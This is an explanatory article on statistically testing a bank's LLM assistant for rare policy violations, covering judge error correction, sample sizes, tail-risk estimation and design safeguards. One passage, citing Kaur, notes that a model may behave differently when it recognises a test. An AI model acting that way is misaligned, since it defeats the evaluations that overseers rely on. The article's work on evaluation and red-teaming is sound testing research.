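### Correcting the flagged rate

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models used as judges. In the example, the correction converts the flagged rate of 1.79% back to (0.0179 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 1%.

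The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so the formula multiplies every chance error in the flagged rate by ten. A judge that flags violations and compliant responses at the same rate has a denominator of zero, and its flags carry no information.

When violations are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can also change the corrected violation rate a lot. Suppose people label 1,000 compliant refund responses and find that the judge wrongly flags ten. The 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With a flagged rate of 1.79%, the corrected violation rate could be anywhere from zero to 1.6%, so even with 1,000 human labels the bank couldn't tell whether the assistant meets the 1% limit.

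### Missed disclosures and false alarms in Clause C

If the judge misses 20% of disclosures of customer data, an assistant at the 0.1% limit produces a correct flag in only 0.08% of cases. Putting this rate into the zero-failure formula gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.001) = 3,743.2

The bank therefore needs 3,744 clean cases instead of 2,995. The number of cases rises roughly in proportion to one divided by the sensitivity.

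| Sensitivity | Clean cases for Clause B | Clean cases for Clause C |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 2,995 |
| 90% | 332 | 3,328 |
| 80% | 373 | 3,744 |
| 50% | 598 | 5,990 |

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, a study of records of AI agents at work, uses the same calculation with a sensitivity of 50% to get its figure of 119 clean transcripts for a 5% limit. Its planning figure for human reviewers is about 75, because it assumes they miss a fifth of violations. For a 2.5% limit, the paper gives 199 reviews at 50% sensitivity and 99 with a perfect judge, but these are the numbers for a 3% limit. The formula gives 239 and 119 for a 2.5% limit.

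These figures assume that no false flags remain. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate will wrongly flag about 37 of the 3,744 responses. An assistant at the limit would add about three correct flags, for a total of 40. The number of false flags varies by chance with a standard deviation of about six, so nobody could tell from the total whether the assistant had disclosed anything.

With enough test cases, the bank could tell an assistant at the 0.1% limit from one that never discloses data. Suppose it wants the first to pass at most 5% of the time and the second to pass at least 80% of the time. The judge would flag 1.079% of the first assistant's responses and 1% of the second's, and telling these rates apart takes about 103,000 judged responses. This assumes the bank knows the judge's false-alarm rate exactly. If that rate were 1.08% instead of 1%, an assistant that never discloses data would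 be flagged about as often as the bank expects for one at the limit. Ruling this out would require human labels on a similar number of compliant responses, whereas people could test the assistant without the judge by reading 2,995 responses.

Having a person review every flag takes much less work. Reading 37 responses might take an hour or two, and if the reviewer clears every false flag, the judge and reviewer together have a specificity of 100%. The test is clean if the reviewer confirms none of the flags. But the reviewer never sees the other 3,700 responses, so any disclosure that the judge missed goes undetected and the bank still needs 3,744 cases. If reviewers also wrongly clear one in ten of the real disclosures that the judge flagged, the combined sensitivity falls from 80% to 72%, and the bank needs 4,160 cases.

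Once people review the flags, the bank should prefer a judge that flags too much. If a stricter instruction raised the judge's sensitivity to 95% and its false-alarm rate to 5%, the bank would need 3,152 test cases and have about 158 flags to review. It would run 592 fewer cases but read 121 more responses.

Combining two judges can have a similar effect. The transcript study used GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for flaws in tests of AI agents. When the flaw was an unclear answer format, the two models caught 25% and 45% of the cases that people had confirmed. Counting a flag from either model raised this to 61% but lowered specificity to 87%, compared with 97% and 89% for the models alone. When the flaw was that the agent could see the answer, the gain was small, from 70% for the better model to 75% for the pair.

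### Measuring sensitivity when violations are scarce

The bank can't assume a sensitivity of 80%. Across the four kinds of flaw in the transcript study, a single model's sensitivity ranged from 17% to 93%, and the same model could be good at finding one kind and poor at finding another. These were flaws in benchmarks, so the numbers don't apply to a bank's policy, but they show how much sensitivity can depend on the clause.

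A judge's sensitivity can be measured only on real violations. According to the transcript study, if a judge catches 85 of 100 confirmed violations, its sensitivity is probably at least 78%. Finding 100 violations takes about 1,000 transcripts if a tenth of them contain one. If disclosures occurred at Clause C's limit of six a year, the bank would need almost 17 years to collect 100.

One solution is to plant violations. The bank can take compliant responses, insert an invented customer's address or balance, and mix them with untouched responses so that the judge can't recognise them by position or format. It can also collect real failures from earlier versions or weaker models. It should include violations that are hard to spot, such as a reply that reveals a former spouse's balance only by implication, because testing only obvious disclosures would overstate the judge's accuracy.

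The transcript study had this problem. The researchers gave agents the correct solution to create examples of agents that could see the answer, but the agents often ignored it and tried to do the task honestly. When the researchers told the agents to reveal that they had the solution, the judges almost always noticed, but these cases were much less realistic. The researchers used the planted flaws to develop their judges and left them out of the reported sensitivities.

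The sensitivity estimated from planted violations is uncertain, and the bank should allow for this in its sample size. Suppose the judge catches 85 of 100 planted disclosures. The bank can split its 5% risk of a false pass equally, with 2.5% for overestimating the sensitivity and 2.5% for getting a clean test by luck. The lower bound on the sensitivity at 97.5% confidence is 76.5%, so the clean test needs about 4,800 cases. If the bank knew that the judge caught 85% of violations, about 3,500 cases would be enough.

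When violations are more common, the bank can also sample the responses that the judge cleared. Suppose the judge checks 10,000 refund conversations and flags 100, and the bank reviews all 100 and confirms 40 forbidden promises. People then read a random 300 of the 9,900 unflagged conversations and find one more forbidden promise. Each of the 300 represents 33 unflagged conversations, so the judge missed an estimated 33 promises and its estimated sensitivity is 40 / 73 = 55%. If the readers had found none, there could still be up to about 98 missed promises, and the sensitivity could be as low as 29%.

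The transcript study used this kind of weighting, with a target of 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Reaching 100 confirmed flaws was still difficult, and the intervals were wide. The people who checked the final set could see the judges' output, which may have drawn their attention to the same flaws and made the judges seem more sensitive than they were. The bank should therefore hide the judge's verdicts from the people who label the responses it uses to measure the judge's errors (its calibration set).

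### Moving the pass threshold

If the bank can't review every flag, it has to allow for false alarms in the pass rule. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, do this in two steps. They first convert the limit L into the flagged rate that an assistant exactly at the limit would produce, which for Clause B is the 1.79% calculated above. They then lower this threshold to allow for chance:

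threshold = f_L − 1.645 · √( f_L(1 − f_L) / n + L² · Se(1 − Se) / m₁ + (1 − L)² · Sp(1 − Sp) / m₀ )

Here f_L is the converted limit, n is the number of judged responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of violations and compliant responses in the calibration set. The three terms under the root represent the uncertainty in the flagged rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false pass.

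Suppose the bank judges 10,000 refund conversations and has a calibration set of 100 violations and 1,000 compliant responses. The threshold is 1.23%, and an assistant passes at least half the time only if its true violation rate is about 0.3% or lower. If the bank knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 1.57% and a true rate of about 0.7% would be low enough. Feng and colleagues call this kind of loss the "oracle gap". Judging more conversations would hardly reduce the gap here, because uncertainty about the judge's specificity accounts for over 80% of the variance.

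For about the same amount of human labelling, the bank could have people judge 1,049 random refund conversations and allow up to five violations. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.3% would pass that test 90% of the time.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on two sets of offensive comments and one set of safety questions, using fairly small language models. The false-pass rate stayed at about 5%. When the judge was accurate, the method rejected fewer good models than a test with human labels alone, but it did worse when the judge was inaccurate. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged responses, so it is weak evidence of how the method performs at a limit of 1% or 0.1%. According to the abstract, the method controls false passes in finite samples, but the theorem includes an additional error that disappears only as the numbers of judged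 responses, labelled violations and labelled compliant responses grow. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their bell-curve approximation may be imprecise for rare failures, and suggest exact bounds as future work.

### Intervals that include calibration error

Lee and colleagues use almost the same three sources of uncertainty to calculate a confidence interval for the corrected rate. They divide the combined standard error by Se + Sp − 1 and add a few imaginary observations to each count to make the interval more reliable in small samples. Their "sensitivity" refers to correct responses, so it corresponds to specificity here.

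They simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct responses and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test responses and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw scores almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's errors cancelled out. They estimate that when this judge marks 30% of responses as correct, it takes about 200 calibration labels to get an interval less than ten percentage points wide. An interval of about that width may be precise enough to compare two chatbots, but it is far too imprecise for any of the bank's clauses.

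Lee and colleagues also state a condition under which a calibrated judge gives a more precise estimate than applying the same human labels directly to test responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the condition implies that both must exceed about 99% at a violation rate of 1%, so the judge's error rate has to be lower than the violation rate it measures. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

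The calculation also shows how to divide the calibration labels. For the Clause B judge, 1,000 labels would be most useful if split into roughly 40 violations and 960 compliant responses, because the judge's specificity matters so much. If people review every flag, nearly all the labels should go to violations.

The bank can choose this division freely because the correction remains valid even if the share of violations differs between the calibration set and the test. However, the judge must be equally likely to catch a violation in either set, and it won't be if the planted violations are easier to spot.

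Another method, prediction-powered inference, requires people to label a random sample of the test responses. It takes the judge's flagged rate for the whole test and adds the difference between the human and judge rates in the sample (human minus judge). Suppose the judge flags 1.79% of all responses. In a random sample of 500, it flags nine and people find five violations. The corrected rate is 1.79% − 4/500 = 0.99%. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, this method usually rejected fewer good models than their own method did. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different share of violations from the test, so the bank can't use it with a labelled sample full of planted disclosures.

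### High agreement does not make raw scores safe

When violations are rare, the rate at which a judge agrees with people is almost useless as a check on its verdicts, though organisations often treat the verdicts as correct if agreement is high. At a true violation rate of 1%, the Clause B judge agrees with people 98.8% of the time, slightly less than the 99% a judge would reach by never flagging anything.

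Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, is 0.57 for the first judge and zero for the second. But Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that even a high kappa does not make raw scores safe for statistical tests. He simulated comparisons between groups that did not really differ. A test with a 5% error risk should report a difference in only 5% of such comparisons, but with yes-or-no verdicts and a kappa of 0.81, often called "almost perfect", tests on the raw verdicts reported one about 37% of the time. For ratings on a scale, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90.

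Agreement averages the judge's errors over all responses, so it can hide differences between groups that make a comparison misleading. Suppose two versions of the assistant both break Clause B in 1% of refund conversations. The new version words its promises less directly, so the judge catches 50% of its violations instead of 80%. The flagged rate falls from 1.79% to 1.49%, and the new version appears better although it misleads as many customers.

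Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real essays, written on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics. Six language models scored the essays, and their average agreed with human scores at a weighted kappa of 0.66. But a standard test on the models' scores found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). He then corrected the result by prediction-powered inference, using 30 human-scored essays per topic, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When he repeated the correction with 300 different random selections of essays, only 3.7% of them led to a false finding.

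Arawjo recommends 30 or more random human labels for each version or group, with an absolute minimum of 15, and says that developers must tune the judge on separate data. These numbers suit comparisons of average scores better than limits on rare violations. At a violation rate of 1%, a random sample of 30 refund conversations contains no violation 74% of the time. If the judge also raises no false alarm in such a sample, the correction treats the judge as perfect and changes nothing. Arawjo notes this problem, which arises when the judge and the human labels agree completely, and suggests adding two imaginary disagreements, one in each direction.

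His formula for the value of a judge is more useful to the bank:

effective human labels = m / (1 − ρ² · (1 − m / N))

In this formula, m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of judged responses, and ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. For the Clause B judge, ρ² is about 0.35. With 10,000 judged conversations, 500 human labels therefore give about the same statistical precision as 750 human labels would alone, which is far fewer than the 10,000 cases the bank might think it has tested.

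A judge can also pass uncertain cases to people. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, let a judge of factual answers search the web when it was unsure and abstain if it remained unsure. They used labelled examples to set how certain the judge had to be for a verdict to be accepted, so that an exact upper bound on the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed below a chosen level. For Clause C, the bank would also have to set a separate bound on missed violations, because if disclosures occurred at the 0.1% limit, a judge that confidently cleared every response would be wrong only 0.1% of the time but would miss every disclosure.

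### When experts disagree about the clause

All these corrections assume that the human labels are right, but experts may disagree about an ambiguous reply such as "you should see the money soon". Suppose that in 1,000 refund conversations the assistant makes four clear promises outside the tariff and gives 12 such ambiguous replies. An expert who reads Clause B narrowly counts four violations, and one who reads it broadly counts 16. With 1,000 cases and a 1% limit, the bank can allow at most four, so the assistant passes under the narrow reading and fails under the broad one.

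The judge's measured sensitivity also depends on the reading. If the judge flags only the four clear promises, its sensitivity is 100% according to the first expert and 25% according to the second. More labels would make each figure more precise but wouldn't bring the two closer together. A majority vote among three experts would produce a single figure, but that figure might change with a different three experts.

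The four studies acknowledge this limit differently. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a rule for resolving disagreements. Feng and colleagues leave subjective judgements to future work. Arawjo accepts that averaging several raters can reduce random mistakes, but warns that the correction cannot "manufacture agreement where none exists". In the transcript study, graders reasonably disagreed about some cases and decided the ambiguous ones together. In one example, a model passed a hacking task using a secret key it seemed to have memorised in training. The human grader and both judges were unsure whether this was a flaw in the test or a fair use of public knowledge.

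The bank can tell an expert's mistake from a vague clause by having two experts label the same responses independently and write down their reasons. If one of them overlooked a sentence and changes the label when the other points it out, the original label was a mistake, and careful double-checking will reduce such errors. If both have read the same sentence and still disagree about whether it is a promise, the clause is vague and its owner has to decide. For Clause B, the bank could add that any statement that leads a customer to expect a refund counts as a promise, including "you should see the money soon".

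Changing the clause also changes what the judge has to detect, so the bank has to relabel the calibration set and measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity again. If the owner can't decide before the test, the bank should report both rates, 0.4% and 1.6%, and hold the release until someone has chosen between them.

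## Violations too rare for ordinary testing

Even with a clear clause and a perfect judge, an organisation can set a limit too low for a test of ordinary size to check. Suppose the executive responsible for customer data decides that six disclosures a year are too many and allows only one in ten years. Clause C applies to 60,000 conversations in that time, so the limit falls from 0.1% to 1 in 60,000. Under the zero-failure formula, the test then needs 179,743 clean cases at 95% confidence, 60 times as many as before. The assistant takes 30 years to have that many relevant conversations. Even an assistant exactly at the new limit has a 26% chance of exceeding the executive's allowance, with two or more disclosures in ten years.

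### Where more test cases stop helping

The bank could probably afford to run 180,000 cases, which would cost $18,000 at ten cents each. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 1,800 of them for reviewers to read. Writing enough independent cases would be much harder. If the bank again had a model paraphrase each template 30 times, and the correlation between paraphrases were 0.3, it would need about 1.7 million prompts from 58,000 templates to match 180,000 independent cases. At ten minutes per template, one person would need more than five years to write the templates.

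Existing test sets are far too small for such a limit. The audit by Kaur, a researcher at the security company APIsec, covers eight public sets of 250 to 2,100 questions each. The table shows how likely a model is to complete tests of different sizes without a violation. The last row applies the same formula to the bank's new limit.

| True violation rate | StrongREJECT, 313 cases | AdvBench, 520 cases | SafetyBench, 2,100 cases | 100,000 cases |
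|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 73.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 60,000 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 96.6% | 18.9% |

The audit is based only on the number of questions in each set and assumed violation rates, so it doesn't show which sets are well designed. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and the smallest set, XSTest, measures whether models refuse harmless requests. Neither would be a sensible test of Clause C, however many questions it had.

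Kaur also calculates the lowest violation rate at which a clean test still provides useful evidence, assuming that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent cases. It is about 1.4 in 100,000, or 1 in 72,000. The bank's limit of 1 in 60,000 is slightly higher than this, but 100,000 clean cases are too few to show that a model meets it at 95% confidence. They give an upper bound of 1 in 33,000, nearly twice the limit. Kaur's calculation uses a much weaker standard than the bank's, requiring only that a clean result halve the odds that the model has a given violation rate as opposed to half that rate.

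The figure of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets, and a bank whose test cases cost ten cents each could exceed it. The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. In one of Kaur's examples, a test set has 25 prompts per template, with a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template. In such a set, 100,000 prompts carry as much information as about 29,000 independent ones, which raises the upper bound to roughly 1 in 9,800.

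A stricter judge that also flags borderline responses would find more violations, and Kaur notes that this can make a category's violations frequent enough to test. But the bank would then be measuring a different event. Without good evidence of how many borderline responses are real disclosures, a bank that showed borderline responses occur in fewer than 0.1% of cases could conclude only that real disclosures are also below 0.1%.

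When violations are this rare, finding one is much more informative than finding none. Suppose the bank runs 520 cases to find out whether the disclosure rate is 1 in 60,000 or half that. A clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by only 0.4%, whereas a single disclosure almost doubles them. For more common violations, such as when the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean cases are stronger evidence than one violation. This is another reason to keep the hard gate for Clause C, even though a pass is weak evidence.

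### A more revealing test instead of a larger one

Kaur argues that testers can gain more from a better way of provoking violations than from extra prompts. The value of a clean result depends on how differently safe and unsafe models respond to the procedure:

factor by which the odds change = (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Here q₁ is the probability that the procedure produces a violation from an unsafe model, and q₀ is the probability for an acceptable one. Suppose a team of experts finds a violation in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were (0.1 / 0.9). Ordinary testing would need about 4,400 prompts without a violation to shift the odds between violation rates of 0.1% and 0.05% by as much. If the team instead found a violation in 85% of acceptable models, finding nothing would lower the odds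 by only a third.

This is a good argument against judging a testing team by its success rate alone. But Kaur chose the percentages to illustrate the formula, and real ones are hard to measure. To measure q₁, the bank needs assistants it knows are unsafe. It could build 20 versions with different faults in how they handle customer records and see how many the team catches. If the team caught 18, q₁ could be as low as 72%, and a clean result would cut the odds to about a third of their previous value instead of a ninth. Measuring q₀ is even harder, because the bank would need versions it already knows are acceptable.

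Repeating the procedure helps only if the attempts are independent. If three teams each found nothing, the odds under the formula would fall to 1/729 of their original value. Suppose, though, that 10% of unsafe versions have a fault that no team using this procedure can find, and that the teams always find the others. All three teams would miss that fault, so the odds would fall only to 0.1 / 0.9³, or about a seventh, of their original value. This is weaker evidence than one team's clean result, because the two extra tests gave an acceptable version more chances to produce a violation but could not expose the hidden fault. Kaur adds that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, which would make a clean result weaker evidence than the formula implies.

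The result makes a serious fault less likely, but it also leaves the executive's question unanswered because it doesn't give the bank a rate to compare with 1 in 60,000.

### Using the model's own probabilities

A language model writes its response one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before each token, it calculates a probability for every possible continuation. The probability of a whole response is the product of these numbers:

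P(response) = P(token 1) · P(token 2 | token 1) · P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) · …

A tester with access to the numbers can therefore calculate how likely a rare response is without waiting for the model to produce it.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) treat the possible responses to one prompt as a tree that branches at every token. Their program uses patterns in the model's internal activations to explore the branches that look most likely to become harmful, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful responses it finds. The sum is a lower bound on the true probability of a harmful response, because the program may miss some. Poor guidance can make the bound too low to be useful, but never too high, as long as the judge that identifies harmful responses does so correctly. In three of the four experiments, the judge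 was a list of forbidden words.

The experiments used two fairly small open-weight models and a budget of 1,000 tokens, enough for about 11 to 95 ordinary responses. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, so its lower bound on the rate of harmful responses was zero and its upper bound was between 3.8% and 28.4%. The tree search usually found a lower bound above zero, although the highest was about 1 in 750,000.

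A lower bound can show only that a model is unsafe, although the researchers describe their method as a way to certify models. Suppose one standard question accounts for a tenth of the conversations relevant to Clause C, and the search finds disclosures with a total probability of 0.02% for that question. The overall disclosure rate is then at least 1 in 50,000, and the assistant fails the new limit even if no tester has ever seen a disclosure. If the search finds nothing, the lower bound is zero and the bank has learned almost nothing. To pass the assistant, the bank still needs an upper bound from ordinary sampling.

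The method also assumes that once a response has become harmful, nothing that follows can undo the harm. This is reasonable for Clause C, because an apology doesn't undo the disclosure of a stranger's balance to a customer. It is less reasonable for Clause B, because the assistant can withdraw a refund promise in its next sentence.

### Sampling from an altered copy

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability itself. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, by changing its internal activations. They then sample responses from the copy and correct for the alteration:

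estimate = (1 / k) · Σ P_original(response) / P_altered(response), summed over the harmful responses

Here k is the total number of sampled responses. This is importance sampling again, but it reweights the model's responses instead of the customers' prompts. Suppose the copy discloses data in 100 of 500 responses, and each of those 100 was 1,000 times as likely from the copy as from the original. The estimated disclosure rate for the original is 100 × 0.001 / 500 = 0.02%. With 500 responses from the original model, the bank would have a 90% chance of seeing no disclosure.

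The researchers tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests. When four of the models answered each request once, using the most likely token at every step, they gave harmful responses to at most 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, these four models had given at least one harmful response to between 18% and 74% of the requests. The altered copies needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling to produce similar estimates.

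However, the comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained nothing harmful. A response with a probability of 1 in 60,000 would be absent from such a sample 85% of the time, so the study provides little evidence of accuracy in the range that matters for the new limit. The estimate also includes the judge's false alarms, unless people review the flags.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. The estimated probability of a harmful response rose from 5 in a trillion to 0.15% for one request, and from about one in a million to 19% for another. These figures are for the most harmful of the 25 wordings, so a typical change would be smaller. The bank would still have to apply the method to a large, representative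 set of prompts, and it would need access to the model's internal parameters, which a bank that rents a model through an online service usually doesn't have.

### Rare inputs in very small models

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), tests methods for estimating how often random inputs lead a model to choose a particular next token. The models had only one to four layers, far smaller than any bank's assistant, and the tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run a model about 65,500 times. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of input.

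Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. One searches for inputs that produce a rare token and reweights them, while the other fits a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolates into its tail. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and the search usually did best. But the search can fail completely if the inputs are too hard to find, so Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation.

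Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reexamined the same small models and found that the search often returned an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted their estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event could become six steps, each with a 10% chance once the previous step has occurred.

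The new method often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more. For Clause C, the bank would have reason to prefer the older method, because an underestimate could lead it to release an assistant that exposes customers' data. Either method would first have to work on whole responses from a full-sized model.

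### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A developer may be able to measure the risk of individual prompts but not test as many prompts as customers will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle this problem by studying how the risk of the worst prompt grows with the number of prompts. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that the model responds harmfully. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities:

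−log₁₀ p(n) = k · n^(−b)

Here p(n) is the forecast probability for the riskiest of n prompts, and k and b are constants fitted to the data. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a disclosure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The left side of the equation falls from 6 to 4, a drop of one-third. The method assumes it falls by another third every time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

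| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ p | Probability for the riskiest prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |

The forecast depends heavily on a few extreme prompts. If the riskiest of the 1,000 had a 1 in 30,000 chance of causing a disclosure, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the curve steadier, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it is still sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

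Researchers used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, mostly for requests about dangerous substances. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, and 34% were too low. Of the misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

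For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because that takes little computation, although a model can reveal the same information in many other sentences. In a smaller experiment, they sampled responses and counted any that contained a telltale word. The forecasts were again fairly accurate, although this experiment had only 10,000 prompts in total.

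The bank would have to extrapolate from perhaps 1,000 prompts to the 60,000 relevant conversations in a decade, which is within the range that Jones and colleagues tested, but it needs more accuracy than they achieved. If the forecast is one disclosure in ten years, a tenfold error in either direction means the true rate could be anywhere from one a year to one a century. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability of at least one harmful response across all prompts, which is closer to what the bank wants to know, their forecasts were off by an average factor of about 20.

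The study also drew its test prompts and its later prompts from the same source, so it didn't measure how wrong the bank's forecast could be after a new product or a change in how customers ask questions. Angell and colleagues tested a similar forecast by randomly dividing 7,725 reworded requests into two groups. Rewordings of the same request could end up in both groups, which makes forecasting easier than it would be with new requests.

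Such a forecast is more useful as a warning than as a pass rule. If the risk rises steeply from the worst of 100 prompts to the worst of 1,000, the bank has good reason to investigate those prompts before release, even if the forecast for 60,000 is wrong.

### What engineers learned from life-critical software

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. The aviation limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that limit takes three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 342,000 years on a single test rig running day and night. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*,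 similarly found that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. These conclusions don't rule out a statistical demonstration for the bank, whose limit of 1 in 60,000 is much less demanding than aviation's, but they are a reason to look at what else engineers tried.

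Adding a second safeguard may reduce the testing needed, because the two failure rates can be multiplied if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the assistant discloses data in 1 in 1,000 relevant conversations, and a separate filter misses 1 disclosure in 60. With independent failures, a disclosure reaches a customer in 1 in 60,000 relevant conversations. The bank could support the first figure with 2,995 cases without a disclosure, and the second with 179 planted disclosures that the filter catches. These 3,174 cases would seem to replace 179,743.

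The saving depends entirely on the assistant and the filter failing independently. If half of the assistant's disclosures are indirect and the filter catches only direct ones, customers will see a disclosure in 1 in 2,000 relevant conversations, or 30 in ten years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli raise this objection to systems that run several separately written programs to protect against errors. They argue that at very low failure rates, no experiment can justify assuming that the programs fail independently. For the bank, measuring how often the assistant and the filter fail together would take as many cases as testing the whole system. The filter is still worth having, but the bank shouldn't claim the rate it gets by multiplying the two failure rates without evidence that the failures are unrelated.

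### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The bank may have other evidence that disclosures are unlikely, such as a review of how the assistant retrieves records. A Bayesian calculation can combine this evidence with the test results, but the choice of prior can then largely determine the answer. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this problem by considering every prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs and using the least favourable result, as *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains.

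Suppose the bank is willing to say only that it is θ confident that disclosures are impossible. The least favourable prior puts all the remaining probability just above the limit L, where a bad assistant is most likely to pass. After n clean cases, the confidence that the assistant meets the limit is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − L)ⁿ)

| Confidence before the test that disclosures are impossible | Clean cases needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
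|---|---|
| 50% | 177,000 |
| 80% | 93,000 |
| 90% | 45,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The earlier evidence has to be strong before it saves much testing. If the bank is 50% confident before testing, it still needs almost as many cases as the zero-failure formula requires. It needs no cases if it starts at 95%, because it has then already assumed the conclusion the test was meant to support.

The belief must also be that the rate is below the limit by some margin. If the bank said only that it was 90% confident that the rate was within the limit, the least favourable prior would place the good assistants exactly at the limit and the bad ones just above it. No test could tell these apart, so the confidence would stay at 90% however many clean cases the bank ran. If the bank were 90% confident that the rate was at most a tenth of the limit, about 50,000 clean cases would be enough.

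Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, applies the same principle to the probability that software will run without failure, a figure that an executive may find easier to interpret. If the bank starts with 90% confidence that disclosures are impossible, the worst-case probability of at least one in the next 60,000 relevant conversations is 10%. After 45,000 cases without a disclosure, that probability falls to about 3%.

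These calculations still assume independent tests. Salako (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, extends the method to tests whose failures may be correlated. Salako warns that ignoring even slight correlation can, in the worst case, lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims". This is a serious concern for a bank that relies on paraphrased prompts. The method also can't check whether the 90% was reasonable, so the bank should require a written justification from someone outside the team.

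### Making the violation impossible

The best justification for high confidence is a design in which the assistant never receives another customer's data. Suppose the assistant looks up accounts in the bank's database by number and is instructed to request only the customer's own. Whether it discloses other customers' data then depends on how reliably the model follows instructions. The bank could instead have the database identify the customer from the login and return only that customer's records, whatever the assistant requests. Even if the model misunderstood its instructions, it would have no other customer's records from the database to disclose.

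Clause C then depends mainly on ordinary access-control software, which is easier to check. Suppose the assistant has 12 functions that retrieve data, and the bank distinguishes five relationships between the logged-in person and the account holder, such as joint holder or former spouse. A tester can try all 60 combinations. The access check should return the same result every time, so each trial is much more informative than a single response from a language model. The tester could still miss faults that depend on timing, for example if the system briefly stored one customer's balance and showed it to the next.

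This kind of checking works only if the design is simple enough. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can analyse a life-critical system accurately only if it has few interacting parts and they fail together in simple ways. The bank should therefore put the access check in one place that every request must pass through. If each of the 12 functions had its own check, a programmer could easily forget one.

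Some data about other people will still be accessible, such as the other holder's payments in a joint account or a relative mentioned in a note on the customer's own record. If access controls confine the risk to a known group of conversations, the bank can again test only that group and apply a less strict limit.

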